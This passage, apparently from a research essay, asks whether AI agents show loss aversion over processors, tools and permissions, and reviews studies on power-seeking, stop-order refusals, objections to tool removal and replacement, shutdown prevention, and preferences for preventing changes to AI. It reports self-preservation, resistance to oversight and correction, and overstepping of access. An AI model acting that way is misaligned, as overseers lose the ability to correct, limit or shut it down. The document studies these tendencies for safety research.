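The judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers upheld 40 of those flags. The corrected rates were 0% for Grok 4 Fast, 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 0.28% and 1.54% for the other five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the estimated cases. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its behaviour to hallucination, such as often starting the next task on its list without being asked.

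To test the method, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs, so it can evidently detect blatant cases. But the researchers had also tuned the judge to ignore unneeded administrator rights where using them is standard practice. The low rates may therefore understate how often models took more access than they needed.

Flagged behaviour was more common in long tasks, with a rate of 8.7% when a model took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% when it took five or fewer. This suggests that models overreach when they are struggling with the work, rather than because they value access for its own sake. But longer tasks also give a model more chances to do something the judge will flag.

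In half of the benchmark's runs, the prompt introduced a possible loss by warning that the model would be terminated if its final pass rate was below 70%. When the prompt didn't mention oversight, the judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks without the threat and 7 of 700 with it. When the prompt warned that the researchers would look for shortcuts, the judge flagged 15 tasks without the threat and 15 with it. These numbers are too small to show any effect of the threat.

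Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat in another way: it went back to repair earlier failures much more often, and wrote openly that it wanted to get its pass rate above 70%. The benchmark had no matching gain, so it can't show whether this was loss aversion. Researchers could add one by telling half of the models that they are already due for termination and will stay in service only if they reach 70%. The outcomes would be the same as in the original version, but continued service would be described as a gain.

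The test needs to control for whether the model believes an order is authorised, as the models' responses to stop orders show. During some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its work, along with a code from its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Both questioned whether the alert was genuine. Claude's doubts were more reasonable because the researchers could send it the alert only as a message from a user. Grok 4 also treated some alerts as attempts to override its safety instructions, and did so twice as often under the threat of termination. That increase hints that a possible loss may matter, but an agent that believes an order is fake would refuse it whatever its loss-aversion coefficient, λ.

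### Objecting to the loss of tools

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, measured how agents react when they are about to lose something. They trained one version of Qwen3.5-35B on principles based on Aristotle's ethics, which encouraged independent judgement and self-worth, and another on principles that encouraged obedience to human authority. A third version learned only from examples of helpful answers.

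Each agent worked as an assistant in an invented organisation and read emails announcing a decision about itself. The researchers counted any action against the decision as an objection, from a polite request to reconsider to serious misconduct. Each figure below comes from 480 replies.

| Decision | Helpful-only | Virtuous | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the agent's main tool and data, leaving its job unchanged | 57.7% | 46.7% | 26.0% |
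| Require a reviewer's approval for its actions | 42.1% | 36.0% | 13.8% |
| Replace the agent and delete its data | 50.6% | 57.3% | 32.7% |

The helpful-only agent objected more often to losing its tools than to being replaced. Concern for the work could explain this, since a replacement would carry on the job, while an agent without tools may be left with a job it cannot do.

The results also varied greatly between organisations. The helpful-only agent objected to losing its tools in 91.2% of replies when it set hotel prices, 85.0% when it handled water bills and 82.5% when it scheduled trains. In the two organisations where it had only email tools, it objected in 17.5% and 23.8% of replies. This contrast fits the idea that agents defend tools more when their work depends on them, since a simple dislike of losing tools should have produced more similar rates. However, the settings also differed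 in other ways.

Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with statements about power and ability. When the statements were about wanting more capabilities, the researchers classed 65% of the helpful-only model's answers as risky. This figure isn't comparable with the 57.7% for losing tools, because agreeing with a statement is a smaller step than acting in a simulated job.

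A small change to the emails would allow a matched test that doesn't involve prices. Half of the agents would have a tool and learn that the company has decided to remove it. The other half would not have the tool and learn that the company has decided not to provide it. Both groups would have the same job, the same expected performance with and without the tool, and the same opportunity to object. If the first group objected more often, the difference would be due to having the tool at the start.

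In 2025 Palisade Research reported that several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes prevented a shutdown that would have interrupted their task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied that the models may have done this because they had conflicting instructions to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, rather than because of any drive for self-preservation.

### Preferences over power and replacement

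In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models directly which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs drawn from a list of 50. Some outcomes concerned AI power, such as an AI gaining 100 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Others concerned the model itself, such as being replaced, or stopping a shutdown or a change to its values. The rest covered money, human lives, animals and world events.

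The researchers used each model's 122,500 choices to give every outcome a utility score, μ, which is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome. They set "no change" at zero so the scores can compare gains with losses. For money, they included both getting and owing the same sums, from $1 to $100 million, but the examples they give for AI power are all gains.

Adding an outcome in which an AI loses 100 GPUs would not be enough, because diminishing returns would affect the comparison as they did in the processor example. A better pair would be "an AI goes from 100 to 200 GPUs" and "an AI goes from 200 to 100 GPUs". If a model cares only about how many GPUs the AI ends up with, the two scores should be equal in size and opposite in sign. If it prefers the increase, the gain-loss ratio is

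λ = −μ(200 to 100) / μ(100 to 200)

The wording would also have to specify whose GPUs they are, because a model could rate it as harmful for another AI to gain 100,000 GPUs and still choose more for its own work.

The study was mainly designed to test whether a model's preferences depend on the task in which it expresses them. The model faced the same choices in a plain question and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the strength of the preferences changed much more. Measured against gaining $1 million, the value of an outcome about AI power typically varied by a factor of 2.31 between the most extreme contexts, and the value of an outcome about the model itself varied by a factor of 2.17.

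In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one human death in six of the seven world regions listed. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that models' preferences about human life and self-preservation are among the least stable, but the evidence for self-preservation is mixed. Changing the context significantly changed the ranks of outcomes about the model itself in 22% of comparisons, compared with 20% for money and 19% for AI power. Two Llama models and Qwen3-30B ranked the outcomes about themselves in the same order in every context. In Mistral Small 4, the correlation between rankings in the two most different contexts was only 0.40.

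A model writing a Reddit post or a video script may also be expressing what it thinks the author would say. The study did not try to separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. Either way, a researcher who asked for the selling price in one kind of task and the buying price in another could find a twofold gap that was not caused by ownership.

### The case for transfer from money

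A model's choices about money might predict its choices about computing power, partly because both draw on the same training text. Human writing describes people clinging to money, offices, territory and privileges. The LessWrong post makes this argument and lists loss aversion and the endowment effect among the human habits that models might inherit. Yechiam and Tarabeih showed how easily models copy choices described in text, and a model that learned a general habit of defending possessions could apply it to computing power too.

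Prospect theory gives a second reason, because it applies to anything people can count as a gain or a loss from a reference point. Foster and colleagues' result suggests that in humans this includes power over others. Many models also change their choices when a problem about money or lives is reworded to present gains as losses. A model that uses its current allocation as a reference point might therefore treat a cut in processors much as it treats a cut in savings.

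Experiments with money could even underestimate a model's tendency to keep computing power and permissions. *The Endowment Effect and Exchange Asymmetries*, a tutorial, notes that the endowment effect is absent for tokens that people hold only to exchange and strongest for goods they intend to use. A language model has no use for imaginary dollars or mugs, but an agent working on a task uses its processors. This would explain how a model could be neutral about coin tosses and still tend to keep its tools.

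The inherited habit may appear only when a prompt brings it out. Under plain prompts, many models treat gains and losses of money about equally. Tak and colleagues found that models' selling prices for ordinary goods were below their buying prices. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, average bids fell further below the item's value when the prompt presented the payment as a deduction from an endowment, the opposite of what a simple account of loss aversion would predict. If these results held unchanged for computing power, an agent might weigh gaining and losing processors about equally, sell them too cheaply or offer too little for more. Strong resistance to losing tools would then need another explanation, such as the task requiring them.

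### The case against

In a real task, an agent that knows its success rate with 4 and with 8 processors can work out what the extra four are worth. In a hypothetical coin toss, nothing depends on the answer, so the model may fall back on a familiar pattern. Reasoning models already follow expected value closely in many lotteries, and they might do the same when facing a cut in processors. Their resistance would then depend on how much the cut lowered their success rate, and a λ measured in coin tosses would do little to predict it.

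Companies also have reasons to train models not to acquire power, and the low rates in the SysAdmin tests are consistent with such training. Nobody has a comparable reason to stop a model from accepting a favourable bet. Another kind of training teaches models to accept correction, including the removal of tools and permissions. Training against acquiring power and training to accept correction have opposite effects on the price gap. In an invented example that shows this, the extra four processors are again worth 20 credits, and the buyer does not count spending as a loss.

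| Agent | Asks to drop to 4 | Offers to reach 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No bias or relevant training | 20 | 20 |
| λ of 1.5 | 30 | 20 |
| Reluctant to acquire power | 20 | 10 |
| Trained to accept removal | 10 | 20 |

The agent that is reluctant to acquire power asks twice as much to give up processors as it offers to get them, so it looks more loss averse than the agent with a λ of 1.5. But it has no loss aversion and is only unwilling to take more. Using choosers would not solve this problem, because a chooser who picks 8 processors is also acquiring power and might be just as reluctant. The agent in the last row would give up processors for half of what it would pay to get them.

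Researchers could separate these cases by repeating the trade with something that gives the model no power, such as an earlier delivery slot worth the same 20 credits. General loss aversion should produce a similar gap for both. A gap only for processors would suggest an effect of training about power, or doubts about authorisation that the prompt had not removed.

Del Pinal and colleagues' results show that training can change how a model responds to a loss. The subordinate version objected to losing its tools less than half as often as the helpful-only version. But the share of risky answers about wanting more capabilities also fell, from 65% to 35%. Training for obedience may therefore make a model less likely both to defend the resources it has and to want new ones, so the asymmetry between the two could stay the same.

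A reversed asymmetry would not necessarily be safe. An operator could take processors back without resistance, but an agent that managed its own budget could lose money as it would with the mugs, by selling processors for 10 credits and buying them back for 20 when its task began to fail. An agent that never objected would also not warn its operator that a cut was about to ruin the work.
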